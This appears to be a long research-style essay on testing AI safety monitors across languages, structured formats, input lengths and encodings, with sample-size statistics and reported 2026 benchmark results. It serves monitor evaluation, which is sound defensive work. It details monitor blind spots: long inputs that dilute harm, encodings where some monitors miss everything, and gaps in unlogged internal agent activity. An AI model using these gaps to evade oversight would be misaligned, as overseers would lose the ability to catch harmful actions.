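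Low traffic is a bad reason to merge regions. Pfohl and colleagues combined several small ethnic groups and patients of unknown ethnicity into one "other" category because the samples were too small. Such merging is normal in medical statistics, but it is risky when an opponent can choose among the merged groups. Suppose an operator merges ten rare languages with equal traffic, and the monitor misses 5% of harm in nine of them and 40% in the tenth. The merged miss rate is 8.5%, but an opponent who uses the tenth language gets 40% of harm past the monitor. Even with too few tests to measure each language separately, the operator can list the misses by language and split the region if they are concentrated in particular languages. The operator should then measure the new regions on cases other than those that suggested the split.

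### Giving every region the same cases

The fairest way to compare regions is to take one set of harmful and harmless cases and make a version of each case for every region. If the Swahili test used different requests from the English one, a higher miss rate in Swahili might only mean that its requests were harder to judge.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger started from 1,220 recorded steps by AI agents, 868 safe and 352 unsafe. They translated only the user's instruction, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and kept every tool call, tool output and label byte-for-byte identical. If a monitor then changed its verdict on a step, the cause could only be the translation or the monitor's inconsistency.

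The harmless cases are essential, because a monitor that flags everything in Swahili misses nothing there but is useless. Astroware had a similar problem when it trained an early version of its classifier on translations of harmful requests only. That version rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly harmful. For the final version, Astroware paired each kind of harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in similar words. Such pairs also make good test cases, since a monitor can't tell them apart by vocabulary alone.

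When asked to translate a harmful test case, a translation model may soften the request or refuse, and the refusal then replaces the request in the data. Astroware's keyword filter for refusals worked in English but missed a Swahili refusal. In Yoruba, more than 27% of one provider's output had degenerated into repetition. If a refusal enters the test set labeled as harmful, the monitor correctly passes it, but the test counts this as a miss. Translation models are least reliable in rare languages, so these errors can make a monitor look worse in those languages than it is.

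Automatic checks are also least reliable in rare languages. Astroware used a second model to confirm that translations kept the harmful intent. In a trial with Amharic, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had a person read all 580 German, French and Turkish translations and English rewordings, and only one needed repair. For Swahili and Amharic, they relied on translating the texts back into English, which is weaker evidence. A rare language may well be the worst region, so it is worth paying someone who reads that language to check the cases.

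Accurate translations can still be unrepresentative of what users write. Models tend to translate slang into polished prose, so Astroware had them name the tone of each request before translating it. Translation also can't supply harmful requests that only speakers of a particular language would think of, so an operator with many users in that language should add cases written by native speakers.

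A monitor built on a language model may change its verdict when nothing of substance in the input has changed. To measure how often this happens, the operator needs a placebo, which is a change that should make no difference. Demirkiran and Ernstberger added a space at the end of each request and reduced double spaces to single ones. They then subtracted the share of verdicts that changed under this placebo from the share that changed under translation. The most sensitive monitor changed 12.1% of its verdicts when requests were translated into Swahili, 10.5 percentage points more than under the placebo. They also reworded the English requests in six ways, including typing errors and a human paraphrase, to check whether any new wording would have had the same effect. A test of formats needs a similar control, such as reordering a table's columns.

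The share of changed verdicts counts changes in both directions, so a monitor that becomes stricter in Swahili may change as many verdicts as one that becomes laxer. The operator therefore also has to compare miss rates and false-alarm rates.

Running a monitor several times on the same input shows how consistent it is. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran each commercially hosted monitor three times on every case, at the setting that should make its output most repeatable. If a monitor misses a harmful case in one of three runs, the case counts as a third of a miss in the average. An opponent who can try again may need only one miss, so the operator should also report the share of harmful cases that the monitor missed at least once.

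Running 60 cases three times, or writing each one in three wordings, does not produce 180 independent tests, because related cases tend to succeed or fail together. The usual remedy is a clustered bootstrap. The analyst draws whole groups of related cases at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many groups as the original, then recalculates the miss rate. The analyst repeats this about 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval.

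Demirkiran and Ernstberger drew whole trajectories, but their 589 trajectories shared only 58 user instructions, and the instructions were the part they had translated. A single Turkish translation raised the share of steps that one monitor blocked from 12% to 92%. Grouping by instruction would have been more cautious and would probably have produced wider intervals.

The same grouping should keep test cases out of the monitor's training data. Astroware put each harmful request in either the training set or the test set, together with its harmless twin, its variants and all their translations. Otherwise a monitor could do well on a Swahili test case because it had been trained on the same request in English.

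### How many tests a region needs

Suppose the true miss rate in a region is 5%. The chance that the monitor catches *n* independent harmful cases in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. So if the monitor catches 59 out of 59, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate for cases of that kind is below 5%. If the monitor misses one case, the operator needs 93 cases to say the same, and if it misses two, 124.

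The upper bound on a monitor's miss rate depends on how many of the tests are independent. Suppose an operator tests 30 harmful requests in four wordings each and the monitor catches all 120. If the results are all independent, the 95% upper confidence bound is 2.5%. If the monitor always treats the four wordings of a request alike, there are only 30 independent tests and the bound is 9.5%.

The 95% confidence applies to one region at a time. If 50 regions all had a true miss rate of 5%, two or three of them would probably pass the 59-case test by luck, and the operator would wrongly consider them safe. To be 95% confident about all 50 together, the operator can divide the permitted 5% chance of error by 50. This leaves a 0.1% chance of error for each region, so each needs 135 cases, the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.1%. This method, the Bonferroni correction, remains valid when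 regions share cases.

| Regions | Tests per region, with no misses | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 5 | 90 | 450 |
| 50 | 135 | 6,750 |
| 2,000 | 207 | 414,000 |

As the division gets finer, the number of tests per region rises slowly, so most of the extra testing comes from the larger number of regions. A computer could run 414,000 tests, but people could hardly check that many translations and labels.

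Requiring a perfect score is also harsh, because a monitor with a true miss rate of 1% would have only a 55% chance of catching all 59 cases. Publishing each region's observed miss rate and its upper confidence limit is usually more informative than reporting a pass or a fail. False-alarm rates need larger samples because the acceptable rates are lower. To show that a false-alarm rate is below 1%, the operator needs 299 harmless cases with no false alarm, though harmless cases are much easier to find.

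### The region that looks worst

Picking the highest of many estimates introduces another error. If 50 regions all have a true miss rate of 5% and an operator tests each with 60 harmful cases, the regions will average about three misses each. By chance, the highest count will typically be about seven, an observed miss rate near 12%. The chance that at least one region reaches seven is 78%. An operator who trusted this result would give extra reviews to a region that is no weaker than the other 49.

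Pfohl and colleagues computed a confidence interval for their worst-performing group by picking the worst group again in each bootstrap sample. This shows how much the maximum varies, but it doesn't remove the upward bias, because each sample also has some groups that look worse than they are by chance.

The simplest remedy is to test the apparent worst region again on new requests and use only the new result. Rewordings of the old requests are not enough, since they may repeat the same bad luck. In 200 new requests from a region whose true miss rate is 5%, the monitor will usually miss between 4 and 16. If the true rate is 12%, it will miss 24 on average.

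The operator should retest several of the regions with the highest measured miss rates, because the worst region may not have ranked first. A region with a true miss rate of 10%, twice that of the others, still has a 14% chance of producing three or fewer misses in 60 tests, which would make it look average or better.

### When the labels are wrong

All of these calculations assume that the cases with harmful labels really are harmful. Astroware checked this by reviewing 1,420 cases in which its own classifier had disagreed with the labels in English benchmarks. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that 51.5% of them were labelling errors, 45.6% were genuine errors by the classifier and 2.9% remained unresolved. Labelling errors made up 77% of the apparent misses, compared with 3% of the apparent false alarms. One benchmark, for instance, labelled a request for a joke about men as harmful. After the corrections,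 the miss rate of the smaller of Astroware's two models fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

Astroware judged its own product against its own written policy, and an operator with a stricter policy might agree with the benchmarks' labels more often. The audit covered only part of the failures, and the report calls the corrected rates conservative because unreviewed failures still count against the classifier. But Astroware reviewed only cases where the classifier and the label disagreed, so it didn't correct cases where both were wrong. A harmless request that was labeled harmful and flagged still counts as a catch instead of a false alarm, and a harmful request that was labeled harmless and passed doesn't count as a miss. Correcting only the disagreements can make a classifier look better but never worse, so the true miss rate may be above 3.1%.

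A short formula shows how much difference labels can make. Let ℓ be the share of supposedly harmful cases that are in fact harmless, *m* the true miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Then:

apparent miss rate = (1 − ℓ)*m* + ℓ(1 − *f*)

If 7% of the labels are wrong, a monitor with a true miss rate of 3% and a false-alarm rate of 4% has an apparent miss rate of 9.5%. When a monitor is good, a few wrong labels can account for most of its apparent misses.

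If the labels are equally inaccurate in every region, the region with the highest true miss rate will still have the highest measured rate. With the same 7% of labels wrong, a true miss rate of 30% would be measured as 34.6%. This is another advantage of using the same cases in every region, since an error in an original label affects all regions equally and only has to be corrected once.

The problem is worse if the share of wrong labels differs between regions, which can happen when translation damages the cases in one language. Suppose two regions both have a true miss rate of 3%, but one has 7% wrong labels and the other 15%. Their apparent miss rates are 9.5% and 17%. The monitor looks much weaker in the second region, and retesting on fresh cases won't help if they come from the same faulty translation process.

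Wrong labels also make the test for zero misses nearly impossible to pass. If 7% of the labels are wrong, even a monitor that never missed real harm would appear to miss about four of 59 cases and would have less than a 2% chance of appearing to miss none.

Before rendering the cases in other regions, the operator should therefore have people check the labels without seeing the monitor's verdicts. Once the results are in, the operator should also read the apparent misses in the weakest regions and a random sample of the catches. This review should cover several regions. If the operator corrects labels only in the apparent worst region, its miss rate will fall, and another region may then look worst only because nobody has checked its labels.

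### What a measured miss rate means for a determined opponent

Larger samples and better labels make an estimate more accurate for harmful cases like those in the test. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to over 20% depending on the choice of test attacks. So when a monitor catches 59 cases out of 59, the upper bound of 5% on its miss rate applies only to attacks like those tested. A determined opponent who can produce the tested attacks can use them or look for better ones, so the measured miss rate, apart from sampling and labelling errors, is a lower bound on what that opponent can achieve.

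Comparisons between regions also depend on how hard testers tried in each one. If they spend a month looking for weaknesses in English and an afternoon on Amharic, English may show a higher miss rate only because they searched longer. Equal effort in every region makes the ranking more trustworthy, although the measured rates are still lower bounds. If testers try several kinds of attack, the operator should plan around the highest miss rate in each region rather than the average across attacks.

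Outsiders usually see even less than the operator does. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, examines what developers publish about monitoring their internal agents. It notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. But Anthropic does not report how many of these reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard a flagged transcript. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which means little if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject.

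GovAI recommends that developers report the share of model outputs that they monitor, separately for each type of deployment. It also asks for the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those attacks that reviewers then escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. Finally, it recommends making synthetic attacks similar to plausible real ones, because the other figures mean little otherwise.

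The separate figures are useful because the losses multiply. Suppose a developer monitors 95% of the outputs in one type of deployment, its monitor flags 90% of the harmful transcripts it checks, later filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 90% of what they see. Only about 62% of harmful transcripts lead to action. If the developer published only the monitor's score, outsiders would see a miss rate of 10% when the real one is about 38%.

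Publishing coverage by type of deployment could show an opponent where nobody is watching. A developer could give the exact figures to an outside auditor first and publish them after closing the largest gaps. Secrecy protects internal deployments only weakly anyway, because an agent working inside the company may be able to learn which of its activities are logged.

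## What has been measured across languages, scripts and formats

Tests published in 2026 found large gaps between regions in small monitors and in specialised monitors trained only to judge safety. Strong general-purpose models used as monitors mostly had much smaller gaps. No simple rule predicts the worst region. It often isn't the rarest language, and two monitors can have different worst languages on the same test cases. Most of the evidence concerns languages, with a few studies on structured formats and long inputs and very little on encodings.

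### Translating only the user's request

Demirkiran and Ernstberger released their translated agent steps as a benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, and ran 19 monitors on it. Three were models they class as frontier (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2), eleven were other general-purpose models, and four were models specialised for judging agents' actions. The last was a control, a copy of Gemini that never received the user's request.

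The table shows eight of the monitors. A size such as 9B is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) in billions. Each increase is in percentage points and is for the language where it was largest.

| Monitor | Miss rate in English | Largest increase in misses | False-alarm rate in English | Largest increase in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.3% | none | 1.2% | none |
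| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.2% | 0.4 (Turkish) | 7.2% | 0.5 (Turkish) |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 2.3% | 0.6 (French) | 33.8% | 5.0 (Amharic) |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | none | 30.3% | 2.8 (Amharic) |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 46.0% | 7.4 (Amharic) | 17.2% | none |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 13.6% | 3.1 (Swahili) | 26.2% | 2.5 (Amharic) |
| Safiron 8B | 58.8% | 3.4 (Turkish) | 18.3% | 0.5 (German) |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 22.7% | 2.0 (German) | 29.8% | 2.5 (Swahili) |

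Only monitors with fewer than 10 billion parameters had statistically clear increases in misses. Monitors with 12 to 30 billion tended to block more harmless steps, and the frontier models changed by about one point at most. Demirkiran and Ernstberger call this pattern a tendency, since some small monitors also blocked more harmless steps. Thresholds may explain part of the pattern. Gemma 4 12B caught every unsafe step in English, but it also flagged 30% of the harmless ones. A monitor that flags so many steps can probably get somewhat worse at recognising harm before it starts to miss any. If its operator raised the threshold to reduce false alarms, translation might cause it to miss unsafe steps too.

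The miss rate depended far more on the monitor than on the language. Nemotron Nano 9B missed 46% of unsafe steps in English and about 53% in Amharic, while Gemini missed 2.3% in both. English tests alone would give an operator good reason to replace the smaller model.

Gemini's verdicts never changed with the language of the request because it could decide from the rest of the record, which was in English. Removing the request left the verdict unchanged in all 3,660 comparisons on the original wording. The result therefore shows little about how well Gemini judges material that is itself in Turkish or Amharic. Evidence on frontier models in the two rarest languages is also thin, because Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not run Claude or GLM in Swahili or Amharic.

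A language's rarity predicted how often small monitors changed their verdicts. Among nine monitors with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average share of changed verdicts, after subtracting the placebo's share, rose from 1.5% in French to 4.4% in Amharic. But rarity was a poor predictor of misses. Each of the four smallest monitors in the table had its largest increase in misses in a different language, and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B caught slightly more unsafe steps in Swahili and Amharic than in English.

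Some weak spots were much narrower than a language. TS-Guard, a specialised model, changed only 9.3% of its verdicts across all the Turkish steps, but translating one request for a hotel recommendation in Paris raised the share of steps it blocked from 12% to 92%, over 26 steps. For one instruction in Swahili, the share fell from 92% to 33%. Several of the largest changes involved long requests that listed many tasks, so these may deserve a region of their own. With 58 instructions and one translation of each per language, though, it is hard to tell whether the type of request or the particular wording was responsible.

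Demirkiran and Ernstberger show where monitors change, but they tested no remedies, such as a separate threshold for each language.

### Translating the whole prompt

A monitor that reads only prompts can't fall back on an English record. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives error rates by language group for Astroware's two classifiers. These are the results for the larger one, which has 4 billion parameters:

| Group | Languages in the test | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
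|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| European | 10 | 1.3% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 3 | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Arabic-script | 1 (Arabic) | 2.6% | 17.8% |
| Indic | 1 (Hindi) | 9.3% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1 (Thai) | 12.0% | 52.6% |
| Average over languages | 17 | 2.5% | 19.2% |

The group names are broader than the evidence supports. Astroware's table does not list the languages, and one passage attributes the results to a separate internal test. But the averages match PolyGuardPrompts, a public test in 17 languages, when each group is weighted by its number of languages in that test. Hindi is the only Indic language in that test, and Thai is the only Southeast Asian one. The 12.0% is therefore not evidence about Vietnamese or Burmese. Astroware also trained its classifiers on seven African languages, none of which appears in the table.

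The comparison with English depends on which English test one uses. In discussing the smaller classifier, Astroware cites a miss rate of 9.5% from a separate set of English benchmarks, which is higher than the classifier's rate in any other group. In the multilingual table, the same classifier misses 0.3% in English, less than in any other group. Its false-alarm rates in the other groups are all several times the 4.3% from the English benchmarks, but its English rate in the multilingual table is 22.1%, and only Hindi and Thai are much worse than that.

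Changing the threshold can't fix a classifier's performance in a language where both error rates are high. In Thai, the larger classifier misses 12% of harmful prompts even though it flags more than half of the harmless ones. If a service received 3,000 harmless Thai prompts a day, the classifier would wrongly flag about 1,580. Having people check them all would use up most of the 2,000 daily reviews in the running example.

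It isn't clear why the classifier does so badly in Hindi and Thai. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so the reason can't be that few people speak it. Harmful examples make up 28.7% of the Indic training data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the classifier does much better. These figures don't support Astroware's own explanation, which is that harmful examples make up too small a share of the training data. The larger classifier raises fewer false alarms than the smaller one in both languages, but its miss rate is higher, at 9.3% compared with 5.8% in Hindi and 12.0% compared with 8.7% in Thai.

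Faulty labels or translations in the test could explain part of the gap. *IndicGuard*, a classifier of similar size, has nearly equal scores in English and ten Indian languages, which suggests that Hindi is not inherently hard to monitor. However, its developers used a different test, so the scores are not directly comparable.

### Conversations and rules in African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as monitors on ten African languages. The test started from questions by 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers. For each question, a language model wrote rules that an AI assistant should follow. Other models then wrote two conversations, one in which the assistant followed the rules and one in which it broke them. The monitor had to judge whether a conversation complied.

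The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for some of the models. In the second column, only the conversation is in an African language, and in the third, both the conversation and the rules are.

| Model | All in English | Conversation translated | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 (671B) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
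| Qwen-3.1 (8B) | 98.0 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| CultureGuard (8B) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| NeMoGuard (8B) | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

These scores are worse than they look, because a monitor that flags every conversation gets an F1 of 66.7 if half of the conversations break the rules. CultureGuard, a specialised multilingual monitor, scores barely higher than that when everything is in an African language, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scores lower.

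The results also suggest that translation can weaken large general-purpose models, which seemed almost unaffected by it in LinguaGuardBench. DeepSeek-3.1 had the highest score with everything translated, but that was 18 points below its English score. The monitor had to understand the African language in this test because it had no English record to rely on. The test did not include current frontier models, which may do better.

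Abdullahi and colleagues also report that PolyGuard and CultureGuard missed a larger share of violations in English than in any other language tested. CultureGuard's F1 score nevertheless fell after translation into the African languages, probably because it raised many more false alarms. An operator who used CultureGuard's F1 scores to find the language in which an opponent could most easily evade it would therefore pick the wrong one.

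The language with the highest average error rate depended on whether the rules were in English or translated. With English rules, rates ranged from 19% in Swahili to 41% in Ewe. With translated rules, the highest rates were 44% in Nyanja and 42% in Luganda, compared with 24% in Swahili. The differences between languages are uncertain because the test had only 39 conversations in Nyanja and 74 in Luganda, compared with 435 in Swahili. Native speakers checked samples in only four languages, which did not include Ewe, Nyanja or Luganda. The effect of translating the rules is clearer, since 11 of the 15 models scored higher when the rules stayed in English.

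### English as the weakest language

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, also found that English can be the weakest language. They tested how often models refuse harmful requests without a separate monitor. They gave 61 model configurations the same 315 requests in each of ten languages and collected ten answers to each, about 1.9 million answers. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether the answers were safe.

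English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. A model might refuse more often in Bengali because it doesn't understand the request, but correcting for this changed Grok's rates by less than one point.

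The 61 configurations come from 16 models, each tested at up to four settings for the randomness of its answers, so they are less varied than 61 separate models would be. At the standard setting, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 models, nearly the same proportion as for all 61 configurations. On a second set of requests, English was the least safe for 22 of 53 configurations, but these included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer from Grok than the first set. Whether English is a model's weakest language therefore depends partly on the requests in the test.

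To separate the possible causes, Zhang, Patel and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the models are the students, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability that model *j* answers request *i* safely in language *L* is:

P(safe) = σ( α*ᵢ* [ (θ*ⱼ* + δ*ⱼL*) − (β*ᵢ* + γ*L* + τ*ᵢL*) ] )

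The function σ converts any number into a probability. The first pair of round brackets describes the model. θ is its general safety, and δ adjusts that for the language. The second pair describes the difficulty of the request. β is its difficulty in English, γ is the general effect of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty that this request has in this language. The multiplier α reflects how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

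When the researchers left out one language completely, the statistical model still predicted which answers in that language would be safe, with an AUC of 0.875. Given a random safe answer and a random unsafe one, it assigns the safe answer a higher probability of being safe 87.5% of the time. The AUC was 0.94 when the model had some data from every language. Without data from a language, it cannot estimate the terms specific to that language, so its predictions have to rely mainly on the AI model's general safety and the request's general difficulty.

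A high AUC shows that the predictions are in the right order, but not that they are at the right level. Two new languages could have the same AUC even if one had twice as many unsafe answers. If the same holds for monitors, an operator could use existing results to choose which cases to try first in a new language, but would still have to test the monitor in that language to learn its miss rate.

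The estimates of τ also suggest that weak spots can be narrower than a language. Language and type of harm together explain only 8.2% of the variation in τ, so most of it comes from particular requests in particular languages. Bad translations caused some of the most extreme values. In Bengali, for instance, a request about hot-wiring a car was mistranslated as one about warming it.

These findings may not carry over to monitors, because a model may recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway, while a monitor only has to recognise the harm. But together with the English results for PolyGuard and CultureGuard, they are a good reason to test English as thoroughly as any other language.

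### Structured formats

Agents can write the same action as JSON (a common notation for structured data), as Python code or as a command for the operating system's shell. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested how eleven monitors handle these different forms. Software rewrote each action, then converted it back to confirm that only the form had changed, so the original labels still applied. Most of the steps came from the collection used in LinguaGuardBench, and another 718 came from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which many of the users' requests are themselves harmful.

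Four of the five specialised monitors raised far more false alarms when given shell commands instead of JSON. On the first collection, TS-Guard's false-alarm rate rose from 8% to 29%, ShieldAgent's from 40% to 67%, Safiron's from 16% to 63% and AgentDoG's from 63% to 93%. The rate for the fifth, StepGuard, hardly changed, although it has only 4 billion parameters and comes from the same research group as TS-Guard. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five monitors are too few to tell what made the difference.

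Writing steps as shell commands did not cause a statistically clear increase in misses for any monitor with full results, and Safiron caught 35 percentage points more of the unsafe steps in that form. On these figures, an opponent would gain nothing directly by switching to shell commands. It could gain indirectly if the extra flags overload reviewers or lead the operator to raise the threshold until harmful commands pass as well.

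Frontier models were much more stable, with no error rate changing by more than 3.4 points. Even so, on AgentHarm, with the actions in their original JSON form, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed about 17% of the unsafe steps and Claude Sonnet 5 missed about 11%. Gemini's miss rate rose to 24% when it did not receive the user's request. The request matters when the harm lies in the request itself, so Gemini's similar performance with and without the request in LinguaGuardBench would not hold for every kind of task.

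Records also differ in whether they include the agent's written reasoning. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed it from the first collection, AgentDoG's false-alarm rate rose by 11.9 points and that of Llama 4 Maverick, a general-purpose model, rose by 3.6, while Claude's fell by 3.2. An operator whose agents sometimes act without written reasoning should therefore test monitors separately on records with and without it. These tests used only one neat style for each form, and the code agents actually write is more varied.

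Markup and field names can also cause false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examines detectors of prompt injection (instructions planted in material that an agent reads). One detector, PIGuard, flagged 24.6% of harmless excerpts from README files, the introductory pages of software projects. Removing the markup for tables, badges and links reduced this to 5.6%. In a test on structured tool outputs, removing the field names reduced its false alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, while it still caught nearly three quarters of the injections.

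The improvement from removing field names largely disappears under a stricter limit on false alarms. At a threshold that allowed a 1% false-alarm rate, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of the injections in the structured outputs, even without the field names. An operator should therefore compare regions at the same false-alarm rate where possible.

### Long inputs

Some of the largest measured gaps are in long inputs. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 configurations of specialised monitors on short labelled passages placed inside neutral Wikipedia text, with total lengths from about 250 to 32,000 words. Some models count twice because they can treat borderline content either strictly or loosely. The table gives the average miss rate across all 15 configurations and the individual rates for four of them.

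| Monitor | 250 words | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 | 27% | 39% | 56% | 69% | 77% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 16% | 18% | 19% | 21% | 31% |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 8% | 11% | 13% | 26% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B), strict | 12% | 15% | 20% | 37% | 67% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 14% | 24% | 86% | 98% | over 99% |

WildGuard misses slightly less than gpt-oss-safeguard at 250 words but more than four times as much at 4,000, so a test on short texts would rank the two wrongly for a service with long inputs. At the longest inputs, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs were not valid verdicts, and Chen and colleagues counted each of these as an error. An operator could reduce the misses by treating an invalid verdict as a flag, but this would cause more false alarms.

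The share of harmless cases that the monitors wrongly flagged rose by only 1.3 points on average between the shortest and longest inputs. An operator who tracks complaints about wrongly blocked requests would therefore notice nothing unusual, even with a miss rate close to 80% on long inputs.

Most of the decline occurs because the harmful passage makes up a smaller part of a longer text. When Chen and colleagues filled the whole input with copies of the harmful passage, the share of cases caught fell by 18 percentage points from the shortest inputs to the longest, compared with 51 points when the rest of the input was neutral. Results will therefore look better for long documents that are harmful throughout than for those with one harmful paragraph, so a test set needs both kinds.

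Input length can also weaken a monitor's coverage. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) studies a monitor designed for inputs of at most 256 tokens. One component cuts off everything after that point. In a test where the monitor had to check an answer against a source text, the answer came last, and the cut removed it from every input of more than 1,000 tokens. The monitor's internal representation of a text also shifts with length, so long inputs match its stored examples less well.

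When an operator divides inputs into length regions, a boundary at the longest input the monitor can process in one pass is not enough, because the average miss rate had already doubled by 4,000 words. Most of WildGuard's decline occurred between 1,000 and 4,000 words, so a single region for everything under 4,000 would hide it. Chen and colleagues did not test frontier models as monitors, and those models' good results across languages and formats do not show that they handle long inputs equally well.

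### Encodings

There is much less public evidence on encodings than on languages or lengths. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tests two content monitors, one of them Llama Guard, on text in various encodings. In nine combinations of monitor and encoding, the monitor blocked nothing, a miss rate of 100%.

These monitors give little protection against encoded text that they can't read, because they rarely block a prompt just for looking suspicious. The researchers used each monitor's internal activity to estimate whether it had decoded a prompt, then counted how often it blocked prompts it had not decoded. This never happened in 26 of the 29 combinations that passed their main statistical check. It seemed to happen for 5% and 8% of prompts in two combinations outside that group, but the estimates of whether the monitor had decoded those prompts were unreliable.

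Two monitors are too few to say how common such complete failures are, and neither is a frontier model. The results also don't show how often harmful material in these encodings reaches a real service, or whether the monitored model could read and act on it. Until an operator has tested an encoding on their own monitor, it is safest to assume that the monitor will miss all harmful material in that encoding.

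## Estimating what the opponent knows and can do in each region

A high miss rate is dangerous only where the opponent can still do harm. If the monitored model can't read an encoding, a harmful request written in it may pass the monitor but get a useless answer. An opponent who doesn't know which region is weakest may try a different one. An operator who plans on miss rates alone ignores both of these limits on the opponent, which is safe but can waste reviews.

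### Ability weights

The *ability weight* of a region, *b*ᵢ, is the chance that an attempt at harm in that region would work if nothing stopped it, divided by the same chance in the region where the monitored model is most capable. It ranges from 0 to 1. The model carries out the attempt whether the opponent is a user or the model itself, so the same weights can be used for both.

Multiplying the weight by the miss rate gives a weighted miss rate, *b*ᵢ*m*ᵢ. With reviews, the figure becomes *b*ᵢ*m*ᵢ(1 − *c*ᵢ). Suppose tests of the model in the five-region example gave these weights:

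| Region | Miss rate | Ability weight | Weighted miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: English prose | 2% | 1.00 | 2.0% |
| B: Other widely used languages | 4% | 0.99 | 4.0% |
| C: Rare languages | 15% | 0.95 | 14.3% |
| D: Encoded or structured data | 30% | 0.50 | 15.0% |
| E: Very long inputs | 20% | 0.90 | 18.0% |

Very long inputs have replaced encoded data as the weakest region. The operator should move some reviews from D to E if the weight of 0.50 is right, but that move helps the opponent if the weight is wrong.

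The miss rates have to be measured on harmful cases that would work. If the test set for region D contains garbled attempts that could never do damage, the miss rate already reflects the model's weakness there, and applying the weight would count it twice.

### Measuring ability on harmless tasks

An operator can estimate the model's ability using harmless tasks that require the same skills as harmful ones. For a coding agent, these could include fixing bugs from instructions in Swahili or editing files in an unusual format. As with the monitor's tests, the tasks should be the same in every region.

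Developers' published scores give a first estimate of what the opponent can do in different languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists models' scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. The table compares the November 2026 figures with those in the October 2025 version.

| Language | Opus 4 (2025 page) | Opus 5.5 (2026 page) | Haiku 3.5 (2025 page) | Haiku 5.5 (2026 page) |
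|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 96.7% | 99.2% | 80.1% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 95.2% | 98.6% | 72.9% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 89.5% | 98.3% | 64.7% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 78.9% | 96.3% | 46.1% | 87.0% |

The two pages use different translations of the test, so small changes mean little, but the change in Yoruba is too large to ignore. An operator who set the weight for Yoruba to 0.46 for Haiku 3.5 and kept it after switching to Haiku 5.5 would be using about half the right figure. If the monitor missed 20% of harm in Yoruba, the weighted miss rate would have risen from 9% to 17% without any change in the monitor. Operators should therefore measure the weights again whenever the monitored model changes.

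For the strongest models, ability weights now barely differ between languages. Claude Fable 5.2's lowest score among the listed languages is in Yoruba, at 98.5% of its English result. Weights can still matter for smaller models, and perhaps for encodings and unusual formats, which these scores don't measure.

Multiple-choice scores also need correcting for guessing, which alone earns 25% when there are four options. If Haiku 3.5 scored 80% in English, its relative score of 46.1% would mean about 37% in Yoruba. That would be only 12 points above guessing, compared with 55 in English, so the weight would be 0.22. Open-ended tasks avoid this problem and are closer to what an opponent would need to do.

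Easy tests can hide differences between regions. Vals AI's *MGSM* (2026), a multilingual set of math questions, no longer covers new models because scores have saturated, with the leader at 95.2%. A small gap on single questions can also grow over a long task. If a model is 98.5% as reliable in a rare language as in English at each of 20 steps, it is only 74% as likely to complete them all. But the model may be able to do most steps in English and use the rare language only for the part the monitor reads, so a low score on long tasks in that language isn't a safe reason to give the language a low weight.

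The tests should measure the most the model can do. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports scores as a curve over reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model uses on a problem. The operator should base the ability weight on the highest score on that curve, because an opponent can choose the effort too. The operator should also use the upper confidence limit instead of the observed score. If the model solves 30 of 60 tasks in encoded data and every task in English, the observed weight is 0.50, but the 95% upper limit is about 0.61.

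### When the opponent can feign weakness

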